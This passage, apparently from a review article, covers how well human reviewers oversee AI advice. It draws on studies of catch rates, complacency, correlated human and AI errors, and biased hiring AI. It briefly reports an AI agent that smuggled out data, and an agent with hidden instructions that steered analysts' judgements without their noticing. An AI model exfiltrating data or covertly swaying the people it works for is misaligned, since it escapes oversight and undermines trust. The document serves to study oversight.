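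In the example above, to keep the catch rate at 80%, the employer must pay the reviewer 4 units per correct answer when the AI errs in 20% of cases, 16 units when it errs in 5%, and 80 units when it errs in 1%. (A unit is twice the payment that would just compensate the reviewer for giving one case full attention.) Over 1,000 cases, the employer pays 3,840 units and gets 160 corrections with the 20% AI, but pays 79,840 units and gets eight corrections with the 1% AI. In both cases, most of the money is paid for answers that the AI would have got right anyway.

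Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate pay schemes do not remove the problem if they reward only the accuracy of the final answers. The necessary pay still grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer, though it may grow much more slowly than 1/*p*. The proof covers random spot checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy. A random check usually lands on a case the AI got right, where a careless reviewer looks just as good as a careful one. Yin and colleagues propose planting known AI errors among the cases and paying a bonus for catching them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however rare the AI's own errors become.

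The result also depends on the assumption that pay never falls below zero. An employer who could impose a large fine for each missed error would not need such large rewards. Doctors and lawyers already face similar penalties, because a serious mistake can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. The paradox therefore fits people who label data for a fee better than it fits professionals with a lot to lose, unless those professionals expect nobody to trace the error back to them.

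According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the paradox can push firms to limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. The overall error rate then matters less, because reviewers can save their effort for cases where a mistake is likely.

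This reasoning assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate and adjust their effort to it, which real reviewers may not do. In the experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company reports. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor the correctness of the AI's first few suggestions meaningfully affected their performance. People might respond to a longer track record, but the result is a reason not to rely on theory alone.

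### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, ran the best-known early test. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew each applicant's maths score and could mark every decision as right or wrong. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

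Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI, with an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, with one that was right about 85% of the time, or with "perfect" recommendations taken from the true scores. Software engineers had built the two imperfect algorithms for an earlier study. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with it before the 32 reviews that counted. The figures below combine the average for recruiters without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of each AI's effect on that average.

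| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, a large and statistically significant difference. But they did not clearly open more sections of each application, so only one of the two measures of effort supports the theory.

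The experiment gives only weak evidence that better AI made recruiters less accurate, though popular accounts say it did. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that gave more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher on it, which is at the edge of statistical significance. He had registered both measures in advance, but an employer who wants the right people interviewed will care more about whether the decisions were correct.

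Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI would have done much better by accepting all of its advice, because their interventions reduced accuracy from 85% to about 74%. Recruiters with the perfect AI knew that it was almost always right, but still went against it in about 15% of decisions. These recruiters were too willing to override the AI, which is nearly the opposite of relying on it without paying attention.

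Collins also notes that the instructions said the 85% AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% AI had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. This wording might explain part of the difference in behaviour. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

Dell'Acqua's theory helps to explain why accuracy did not clearly fall. In his model, a recruiter who makes an effort always reaches the right decision. Results are therefore perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter checks everything, and when it is flawless, because no checking is needed. Mistakes occur only when the AI is good enough to discourage effort but still makes errors. Real recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so extra effort could also lead them to reject correct advice more often. Dell'Acqua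 acknowledges that perfect accuracy is a simplification. He expects the same tension in a more realistic model, with accuracy falling less steeply at first as the AI improves.

The experiment also allows a rough estimate of the catch rate. Each decision had only two possible answers, so the AI's accuracy, the recruiters' accuracy and how often the two agreed determine how often recruiters accepted or rejected the AI's correct and incorrect answers. The published averages imply that, in every 1,000 decisions, recruiters accepted about 14 of the 75% AI's 250 mistakes and about 73 of the 85% AI's 150 mistakes. The catch rate would therefore have fallen from about 95% to about 50%. Accepted AI mistakes would have risen from about 5% to 28% of the recruiters' errors, and the rest in both groups would have been correct AI answers that recruiters rejected.

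A catch rate of 95% is hard to believe, though, because it would mean recruiters judged the applications the AI got wrong far more accurately than they judged applications in general when working alone. The averages come from separate regressions that adjust for differences between recruiters, so they may not be exactly consistent with each other. They suggest that the catch rate fell but cannot show by how much.

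The effect of the AI's accuracy seemed to depend on recruiters' experience. About 72% of recruiters said they had considerable recruitment experience. They were about 76% accurate with the AI that was 75% accurate, and 74% with the one that was 85% accurate. Less experienced recruiters were about 70% accurate with the first and 72% with the second. With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters did slightly worse than the others, at 84% against 87%. Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced recruiters were more likely to think for themselves, which improved their accuracy with the weak AI but reduced it with the perfect one. This is plausible, but the differences in recruiters' accuracy between the two imperfect AIs are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

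### Teachers who thought an AI had given the grade

People may also respond to what they believe about an adviser, regardless of how accurate it is. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and then gave a final mark. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the suggestion came from a colleague and told the others that it came from an AI.

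The suggested mark was always wrong, and a checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw a student with four correct answers, who deserved 8 out of 10, so the suggested mark was too harsh. Others saw a student with one correct answer, who deserved 2, so the suggested mark was too lenient.

Teachers corrected a suggested mark that was too harsh less when they believed it came from an AI. Their final marks were on average about 1.6 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.4 when they believed the suggestion came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. The label made no clear difference when the suggested mark was too lenient. The results for lenient marks are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but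 the researchers compared the two effects directly and found a statistically significant difference.

Teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who were confident with technology showed clear deference to the harsh AI mark, while other teachers did not. The differences between some of these groups could still be due to chance. Goulas and colleagues warn against assuming that technically confident staff will be better at overseeing AI.

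The reason for the deference is less certain. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people interpret strictness in an AI as competence. The study's statistical analysis links the effect to how able and responsible teachers thought the grader was. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, and may have adjusted the ratings to justify those marks. They also rated the AI as less able than a human colleague even when its mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with deferring to it because it seemed more competent. In Dolan's (2026) *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou says that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant.

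This experiment keeps the case and the error identical, so the difference cannot be due to harder mistakes, as it might be when a better AI errs mainly on difficult cases. But it compares an AI with a human colleague, and teachers who think an AI is stricter or more consistent do not necessarily think it is more accurate. The experiment shows that beliefs about the source can change how much of an error people correct, but not that people catch a smaller share of mistakes as an AI improves.

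### A failing AI that few physicians noticed

A reviewer who relies on a good AI also needs to notice if it stops being good. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants in Germany, whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of AI recommendations. The researchers told them the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests.

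The researchers edited the recommendations so that the AI got steadily worse. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired the sound with the visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. They chose the recordings to be about equally difficult throughout.

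Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others first classified the recording themselves, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected the second group to do better, because people who have already committed to a judgement should find it easier to question the AI.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the AI's mistakes in that block. Yet only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. People can apparently catch many of an AI's individual mistakes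 without recognising that the system is failing.

Judging the recording before seeing the recommendation did not help overall. In the last block, participants who judged first were correct 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first, though with 24 people in each group, the size of this difference is uncertain. The initial judgments of participants who judged first were just as accurate in the last block as in earlier ones, but they often abandoned a right answer after seeing the recommendation.

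A loss of confidence may help explain why. Participants in the group that judged first became less confident in their initial answers as the experiment went on, even though those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI because they believed it was right 96% of the time.

Deferring to the AI would be reasonable in any single case. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the physician should expect the AI to be right in about six out of seven disagreements. But the physician should also expect to disagree with the AI in only about two cases out of ten, so a much higher rate is a warning sign. If the AI were always wrong, they would disagree in about eight out of ten. Someone who considers each case separately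 could make a sensible choice every time and never notice that disagreements have become far too frequent.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight. Under the first, people and AI together do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they do no worse than people alone. Participants missed one of these standards in every block. With the 90% AI, they were less accurate than the AI, so they must have answered wrongly in at least about a tenth of the cases it got right. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working alone.

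Every participant saw the AI's accuracy decline in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results, although the steady accuracy of the initial answers makes this less likely. The mismatch between sound and picture makes the last block hard to interpret. No group had an AI that was unreliable from the start, so the trial can't show whether the good early recommendations made the later errors harder to catch. An AI whose accuracy slips from 95% to 85% over several months would also give physicians a much weaker signal than one that falls from 90% to zero in 40 recordings.

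### Physicians who could see the results of their decisions

The participants in the heart-sound trial had to judge the AI mainly by whether it agreed with them. Physicians who can see what happens to their patients have better evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians this evidence after every decision, but the physicians still struggled to learn that the AI was wrong.

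In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

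The physicians gave the drug more often to the patients labelled "highly sensitive". They generally trusted the classification, rating its reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average, although nothing in the patients' outcomes supported the classification. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the physicians did not realise this.

Mistaken labels are hard to catch partly because following them creates evidence that seems to confirm them. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 24 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and to 12 of the 30 others. About 18 patients in the first group will recover, but only about 12 in the second. The label appears to predict recovery only because the physician treated more of the patients who had it. To discover the mistake, the physician would have to compare recovery in the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients.

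The experiments do not show that physicians are especially credulous about AI. No group received the same labels from a human specialist, and DHInsights reports that the results closely resembled those of the same researchers' earlier study of non-doctors. The label was also the only medical information the physicians had about each patient, so their expertise was of little use. In practice they would have more information, but outcomes can take months to appear and have many other causes.

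In either setting, the clearest evidence that an AI is failing may be patterns across many cases, which an individual physician can't easily see. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for spotting malfunctions, because they can use monitoring tools to compare results over time and between patient groups.

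## Does AI advice make people's mistakes more alike?

People who see an AI's advice tend to make more of the AI's mistakes, and people who use the same AI probably share more mistakes. In data from Shi and colleagues, the correlation between raters' errors and a model's errors was about 0.4 when raters worked alone and above 0.6 when they had the model's help. Advice does not explain all the overlap, because people and AI also find many of the same cases hard. The best experiment on many people with one adviser used judgement calls that have no right answer, so it shows that advice makes people's choices more alike, but not that it makes them wrong.

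### How to measure shared mistakes

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, imagines a laboratory researcher who notices 80% of safety hazards and an AI assistant that notices 70%. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards. Radpour uses the example to argue that an AI with mediocre accuracy can still make a laboratory much safer, as long as it misses different hazards than the people who work there do.

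If the misses are not independent, the sum needs another term:

P(both wrong) = P(person wrong) × P(AI wrong) + covariance

The covariance is the gap between how often both are actually wrong and how often independent mistakes would coincide. Researchers often rescale it into a correlation, φ (phi), which is 0 for independent mistakes and positive when mistakes coincide more often than that. For a person with error rate *p* and an AI with error rate *q*:

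covariance = φ × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

For Radpour's researcher and AI, the square root is about 0.183. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between unaided people and language models. If the researcher and AI were that correlated, multiplying 0.41 by 0.183 would add about 7.5 percentage points to the 6% expected from independent misses, so both would miss the same hazard about 13.5% of the time.

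| Error correlation (φ) | Both wrong | Unaided catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 80% |
| 0.20 | 9.7% | 68% |
| 0.41 | 13.5% | 55% |
| 0.60 | 17.0% | 43% |

The researcher notices 80% of hazards in every row, but the share of the AI's misses that the researcher would notice falls from 80% to 43%. (The correlation cannot reach 1 here. Both can be wrong in at most 20% of cases, which puts the limit at about 0.76.)

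In a hybrid decision where the reviewer only chooses between their own answer and the AI's, the error rate can't be lower than the chance that both answers are wrong. It will usually be higher, because the reviewer can also choose the wrong answer when the other is right. Radpour's 6% figure assumes that people act on every hazard that either they or the AI notice, and Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on this.

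Two decision-makers can also be wrong on the same case but give different wrong answers. These count as a shared error under the correlation φ, which measures only whether mistakes fall on the same cases. In an example from Shi and colleagues' study, three raters each named a different wrong Danish film director, and all three count as sharing an error.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

People can make the same mistakes without ever communicating. Software engineers have tried to make critical programs safer by having separate programmers write several versions from one specification, so that a fault in one version would do little harm if the others gave the right answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested this idea with 27 independently written programs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent failures would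 have, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

In a model by Eckhardt and Lee, this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Cases vary in difficulty. One party gets case *x* wrong with probability *b*(*x*), and the other with probability *t*(*x*). On any single case the two mistakes are independent, so both parties err with probability *b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*). The average of this product over all cases equals the product of the two average error rates plus the covariance of *b* and *t*, which is positive if the cases that are harder for one party are also harder for the other.

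In an invented example, 800 of every 1,000 cases are routine and 200 are hard. The person and the AI never see each other's answers. The older AI is wrong in 30% of cases and the person in 20%, the same error rates as in Radpour.

| Per 1,000 cases | Routine (800) | Hard (200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Older AI wrong | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| Person and older AI both wrong | 16 | 84 | 100 |
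| Newer AI wrong | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Person and newer AI both wrong | 2 | 84 | 86 |

With the older AI, the human and the AI are both wrong in 100 cases, compared with the 60 expected if their errors were independent. The newer AI makes far fewer mistakes on routine cases but no fewer on hard ones. Shared errors fall only slightly, from 100 to 86, while the AI's total errors fall from 300 to 160. The unaided catch rate therefore drops from 67% to 46%, and the error correlation rises from about 0.22 to about 0.37.

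The person in this example works just as carefully with either AI. A catch rate that falls as AI improves therefore doesn't prove that reviewers have become complacent, because the AI may have stopped making the mistakes that were easy to spot. If an AI instead improved mainly on cases that people find hard, the overlap between its errors and theirs would shrink. Ghanem notes that Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately different methods in software can, in principle, fail together even less often than independent ones would.

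### How much the overlap grows with advice

Shi and colleagues' study of online raters lets us compare how much errors overlap with and without AI help. On the held-out questions, the correlation between unaided raters and a model was 0.41, against 0.60 between the two models, Sonnet and Gemini. People were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. A less accurate reviewer can be more useful than a more accurate one if its mistakes overlap less with those of the model it reviews.

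The published totals for all 3,957 questions allow the same calculation for raters who had help.

| | Both wrong, per 1,000 | Expected if independent | Excess | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone, compared with Sonnet | 220 | 130 | 90 | 0.39 |
| Raters with Sonnet's candidate answers | 276 | 133 | 143 | 0.62 |
| Raters alone, compared with Gemini | 234 | 137 | 97 | 0.41 |
| Raters with Gemini's subtasks | 286 | 130 | 156 | 0.68 |

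Shi and colleagues measure error overlap by the excess, which is the covariance, instead of φ. By this measure too, overlap rises with either kind of help, by about 60%. When raters saw Sonnet's candidate answers, their errors overlapped with Sonnet's about as much as Gemini's did. Asking these raters to find Sonnet's mistakes was no longer much different from asking another language model.

The overlap among unaided raters cannot come from advice, so the most likely cause is that some questions are hard for both people and models. The increase with help is roughly what we would expect if the advice influenced raters, though the comparison is only observational. Faulty answer keys may exaggerate both figures. The researchers required the keys to be at least 90% accurate, so a person and a model could still both give the true answer and be marked wrong. They found one such transcript, in which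 an AI agent had smuggled out data. Raters with help had called the agent suspicious, but the key labeled it not suspicious.

Some of the differences that advice erodes are valuable. Among the questions about household robots, on tasks that named specific objects and actions, unaided raters correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that raters accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that raters refused, while raters accepted one that Sonnet refused. The raters were more cautious than Sonnet, and Sonnet's answers made up for their excess caution on safe tasks.

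Raters were less cautious with AI help. Their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidate answers and to 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. A robot usually does more harm by carrying out a dangerous instruction than by refusing a harmless one, so the errors may have become more serious as well as more like the model's. However, only 11 people judged these questions without help, and a different 11 might have been less cautious.

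### Advisers that make human-like mistakes

Shared difficulty and influence reinforce each other, although they are easy to distinguish in theory. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi showed this in experiments with 901 people (*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, 2022). Participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their date again, or whether the person in a photograph was over 21.

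The researchers first asked 305 people to judge 50 cases of one kind without advice, to find out which cases people found hard. They then built three kinds of artificial adviser, all equally accurate, by changing some of the correct answers to wrong ones. "Human-like" advisers were wrong only on the cases that people most often got wrong, "anti human-like" advisers were wrong only on the cases that people most often got right, and the third kind made errors at random.

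The other 596 people each answered 50 questions with one of these advisers, answering before and after they saw the advice. For the first 25 questions, they learned whether they and the adviser had been right, so they could form an opinion of the adviser. For the last 25, they got no feedback and earned or lost ten cents per answer.

| | Human-like adviser | Anti human-like adviser |
|---|---|---|
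| Advice contradicted the first answer | 26% | 57% |
| Contradicting advice that people accepted | 43% | 26% |
| All answers that people changed to match the advice | 11% | 15% |

Participants rated the human-like adviser as more useful, predictable and accurate than the other adviser, although it was no more accurate. They were also much more likely to defer to it when it contradicted them.

People switched to the human-like adviser's answer more often, even when it was wrong. The researchers' statistical model implies that people who had a right answer gave it up for wrong advice about 34% of the time with the human-like adviser and about 12% of the time with the anti human-like one. Many people were already wrong on the cases the human-like adviser got wrong, and its advice persuaded a larger share of those who were right. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people lose trust in an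 adviser after mistakes that look absurd, but forgive mistakes they could have made themselves. People may also be less sure of their answers on hard cases, which would make them easier to persuade whatever they thought of the adviser.

If a better AI is wrong mostly on the cases that people find hard, it becomes more like the human-like adviser, and its remaining errors would be the ones people are least likely to notice and most likely to accept. However, the study's advisers were extreme by design, and real systems fall somewhere between them. Final accuracy was slightly higher with the anti human-like adviser, at the edge of statistical significance, because people kept most of their right answers and had more of their wrong ones corrected.

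Choosing the most skilled people as reviewers may not be safer, because a 2026 study of face recognition suggests that skill could also bring their judgements closer to the AI's. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of face recognition and compared their judgements of facial similarity with those of six algorithms. People who scored higher on the test agreed more with the algorithms. According to Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, the difference was 15 percent or more, depending on the algorithm. This matters because police forces often have a person confirm the matches that such software proposes.

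But two judges can agree more often just because both are more accurate, without their mistakes becoming more alike. If each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent mistakes, they agree on 68% of them. If each is right 90% of the time, still with independent mistakes, they agree on 82%. Skilled recognisers may agree with the algorithms just because both are usually right. To find out whether they also make the same mistakes, researchers would need to look only at the pairs of faces that an algorithm gets wrong. The study compared people and algorithms working separately, so it does not show what happens when a person sees the algorithm's answer first.

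### Fifty analysts and one agent

If advice draws each person towards the AI, it should also draw people towards each other. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a randomised trial that tested this on 50 professional analysts. All specialised in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). They had data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advice service. Each analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or close it.

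The analysts had to make four technical decisions, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use. Each decision had two defensible options, and without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to give it up if the data clearly supported the other one.

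In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed. Neither experience nor education reliably protected them from the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

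In the trial, the agent favoured different options for different analysts, so it did not make their choices all alike. A commercial product would more likely favour the same option for everyone. Suppose that, with the coin flips, two analysts agree on each decision half the time. If the agent favours the same option for both, and each follows it 86% of the time, they agree 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of the time. They agree on all four decisions about 33% of the time, compared with about 6% with the coin flips. Of 50 analysts, around 43 would choose the same option on each decision. A reader would see a strong professional consensus even though the evidence supported either answer.

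The technical decisions also affected the conclusions. The agent's leanings on the four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Another coin flip determined which recommendation the agent preferred, but this had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be chance. The agent apparently influenced the outcome mostly through choices of method, which a manager who reads only the recommendation is least likely to check. The 82% comes from an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned in advance. They registered their main analyses only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick points out.

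The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Someone comparing several such reports would find the same reasons in each and could easily mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

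Both options were reasonable every time, so these results don't show that the analysts made mistakes. An analyst with no strong preference loses nothing by accepting a well-argued suggestion. The trial measured correlation in the analysts' judgements, not in their errors, so it can't show how often they would have followed the agent into a plainly wrong choice.

The agent may have prevented many mistakes. IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses made with AI had serious flaws of method or code, compared with 55% of those made without it, and that the median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. But only 11 analysts worked without AI, so 55% means about six people. The coin flips determined which option the agent favoured, not who had an agent, so the 11 may have differed from the others in skill or effort. If the difference is real, the agent prevented many of the serious mistakes that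 individual analysts make, but it also replaced part of their disagreement with a shared leaning.

### When many organisations depend on one system

Shared errors can be harmful even if they are no more frequent than independent ones. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a suitable applicant who applies to all five has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of being rejected by every one. If all five follow the same algorithm, the chance is 20%, because they all reject the same people.

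Employers can lose as well. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same applicants. Each firm can rank them with a common algorithm or with its own human evaluator, who is somewhat less accurate. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two firms together would hire better people if both used human evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the next applicant on the same imperfect list, whereas a separate ranking might identify someone the algorithm had undervalued. A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the problem because a second ranking would have few errors to correct.

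That model leaves out the people who review an algorithm's recommendations. Reviewers could restore some variety if they disagreed with the algorithm on different cases. The analysts in Anthropic's trial departed from the agent's preference only 14% of the time, so they would restore little variety.

Organisations could also buy from different suppliers, but language models from different companies often make errors in the same cases. Shi and colleagues measured their correlation of 0.60 between a model from Anthropic and one from Google. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the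 same company, and also between larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Ghanem describes the same problem in software security, where companies increasingly use language models to write code, check it and attack it to find weaknesses. Nine models wrote about 331,000 programs, at least 62% of which were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. In 2026, two research groups repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of human programmers, and both found that the agents' programs often failed on the same inputs.

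Engineering standards usually treat a check as independent if it is done by a separate organisation with its own staff and budget. Ghanem argues that this separation no longer makes the check independent if both organisations use the same model, or models with much the same training data. A person who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view is not an independent check either, because their mistakes then depend partly on the AI's.

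Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence for each pair of maker and checker. The measure is the rate at which a checker misses the maker's errors, divided by the rate at which the same checker misses errors from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently. If a reviewer misses 30% of an AI's errors but only 10% of comparable errors from other sources, the ratio is 3. Ghanem has not yet tested the measure on people who review AI advice. The errors from elsewhere would also have to be equally difficult, or the ratio would reflect differences in difficulty as well as the reviewer's deference.

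### Mistakes that outlast the advice

People may keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested this in three experiments, published in 2023 as *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants sorted samples in a simulated medical task, some with suggestions from an AI that made a systematic error. Those who received the suggestions made the same kind of error more often than participants who never had the AI's help, and they still did so when they later sorted samples without it.

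People may pick up an AI's systematic errors more easily than random ones because systematic errors look like a rule. Someone who repeatedly sees an AI mislabel the same kind of sample in the same way can learn that label along with the rest of the task. Participants were also new to the task, and specialists with years of practice may have firmer habits that are harder for AI advice to change.

The finding makes unaided accuracy harder to measure. A hospital that switched off its AI for a week to test its radiologists alone would be testing people who had already learned from the AI, including from its mistakes. Their unaided catch rate could then look low, and the hospital would underestimate how much the AI had changed their judgement. Bernstein and colleagues avoided this problem by having their radiologists read the chest X-rays without AI first.

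## Do human reviewers correct an AI that favours one demographic group?

Reviewers usually reduce an AI's bias without removing it, so their final decisions tend to be fairer than its recommendations. In two experiments that varied the AI's bias, though, people working without any AI were fairer still. A large study of Danish recruiters suggests the opposite, but the recruiters chose when to use the AI, which makes the comparison less certain.

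### Why bias is harder to catch than a wrong answer

A reviewer can often catch an ordinary mistake by examining the case closely. But each recommendation from a biased AI may look reasonable, and the bias shows only when the reviewer compares recommendations for many people.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. In the first round, each participant saw five men and five women, along with predictions from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. It predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay. Picking five of the ten at random would favour men at least this much half the time. With 500 men and 500 women, the same rates would mean predicting repayment for 300 men and 200 women, a gap that would almost never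 occur by chance. But a reviewer who works through applications one by one may never see those totals.

An AI can also discriminate against women without using gender. Some of Goyal and colleagues' participants saw each applicant's university instead of their gender, and the AI marked down applicants from women's colleges. Participants who saw how much each detail had influenced the AI were better at recognising its unfairness when gender was one of the details, but not when university replaced it. Some took the low weight on a women's college as a sign of a bad school, and one wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college".

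### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people recruited online screened job candidates for 16 occupations, eight well paid (such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner) and eight poorly paid (such as housekeeper and usher). In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth lacked the right qualifications. All had men's names, and their names and memberships of student and community groups signalled their race.

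Each participant completed one round without AI and then three with simulated AI advice, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The neutral AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models preferred White candidates when ranking CVs, then either copied that preference or reversed it.

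The researchers dropped rounds in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate, so in the 1,526 rounds they analysed, participants always chose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they chose two White candidates.

| AI's advice | Well-paid jobs: AI favoured White candidates | Well-paid jobs: people did | Poorly paid jobs: AI favoured White candidates | Poorly paid jobs: people did |
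|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias for non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference without AI or with neutral advice. When the AI favoured a group, they favoured it too, whichever group it was. Some of the shifts under moderate bias could be due to chance, but all the shifts under severe bias were statistically significant.

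Participants who favoured White candidates still chose one non-White candidate, so the 90% figure is easy to misread. For well-paid jobs, the figures imply that severe AI bias in favour of White candidates raised a White candidate's chance of an interview from about 75% to 95% and lowered a non-White candidate's chance from about 75% to 55%.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good. Forty people had rated a larger set of work histories, and the researchers used the four with the most similar ratings for each job. Following the AI therefore didn't make participants' choices less accurate, and there was no wrong answer to catch. They had to favour one group in every round, and the AI's recommendation gave them an easy way to choose which one.

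They also had little chance to notice a pattern, because each participant saw the severely biased advice only once. An AI that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose both White candidates one time in six. It would do so for ten jobs in a row only about once in 60 million times. The experiment shows how easily reviewers adopt an AI's preference when nothing else separates the candidates, but not how often they would reject a stronger candidate because the AI did.

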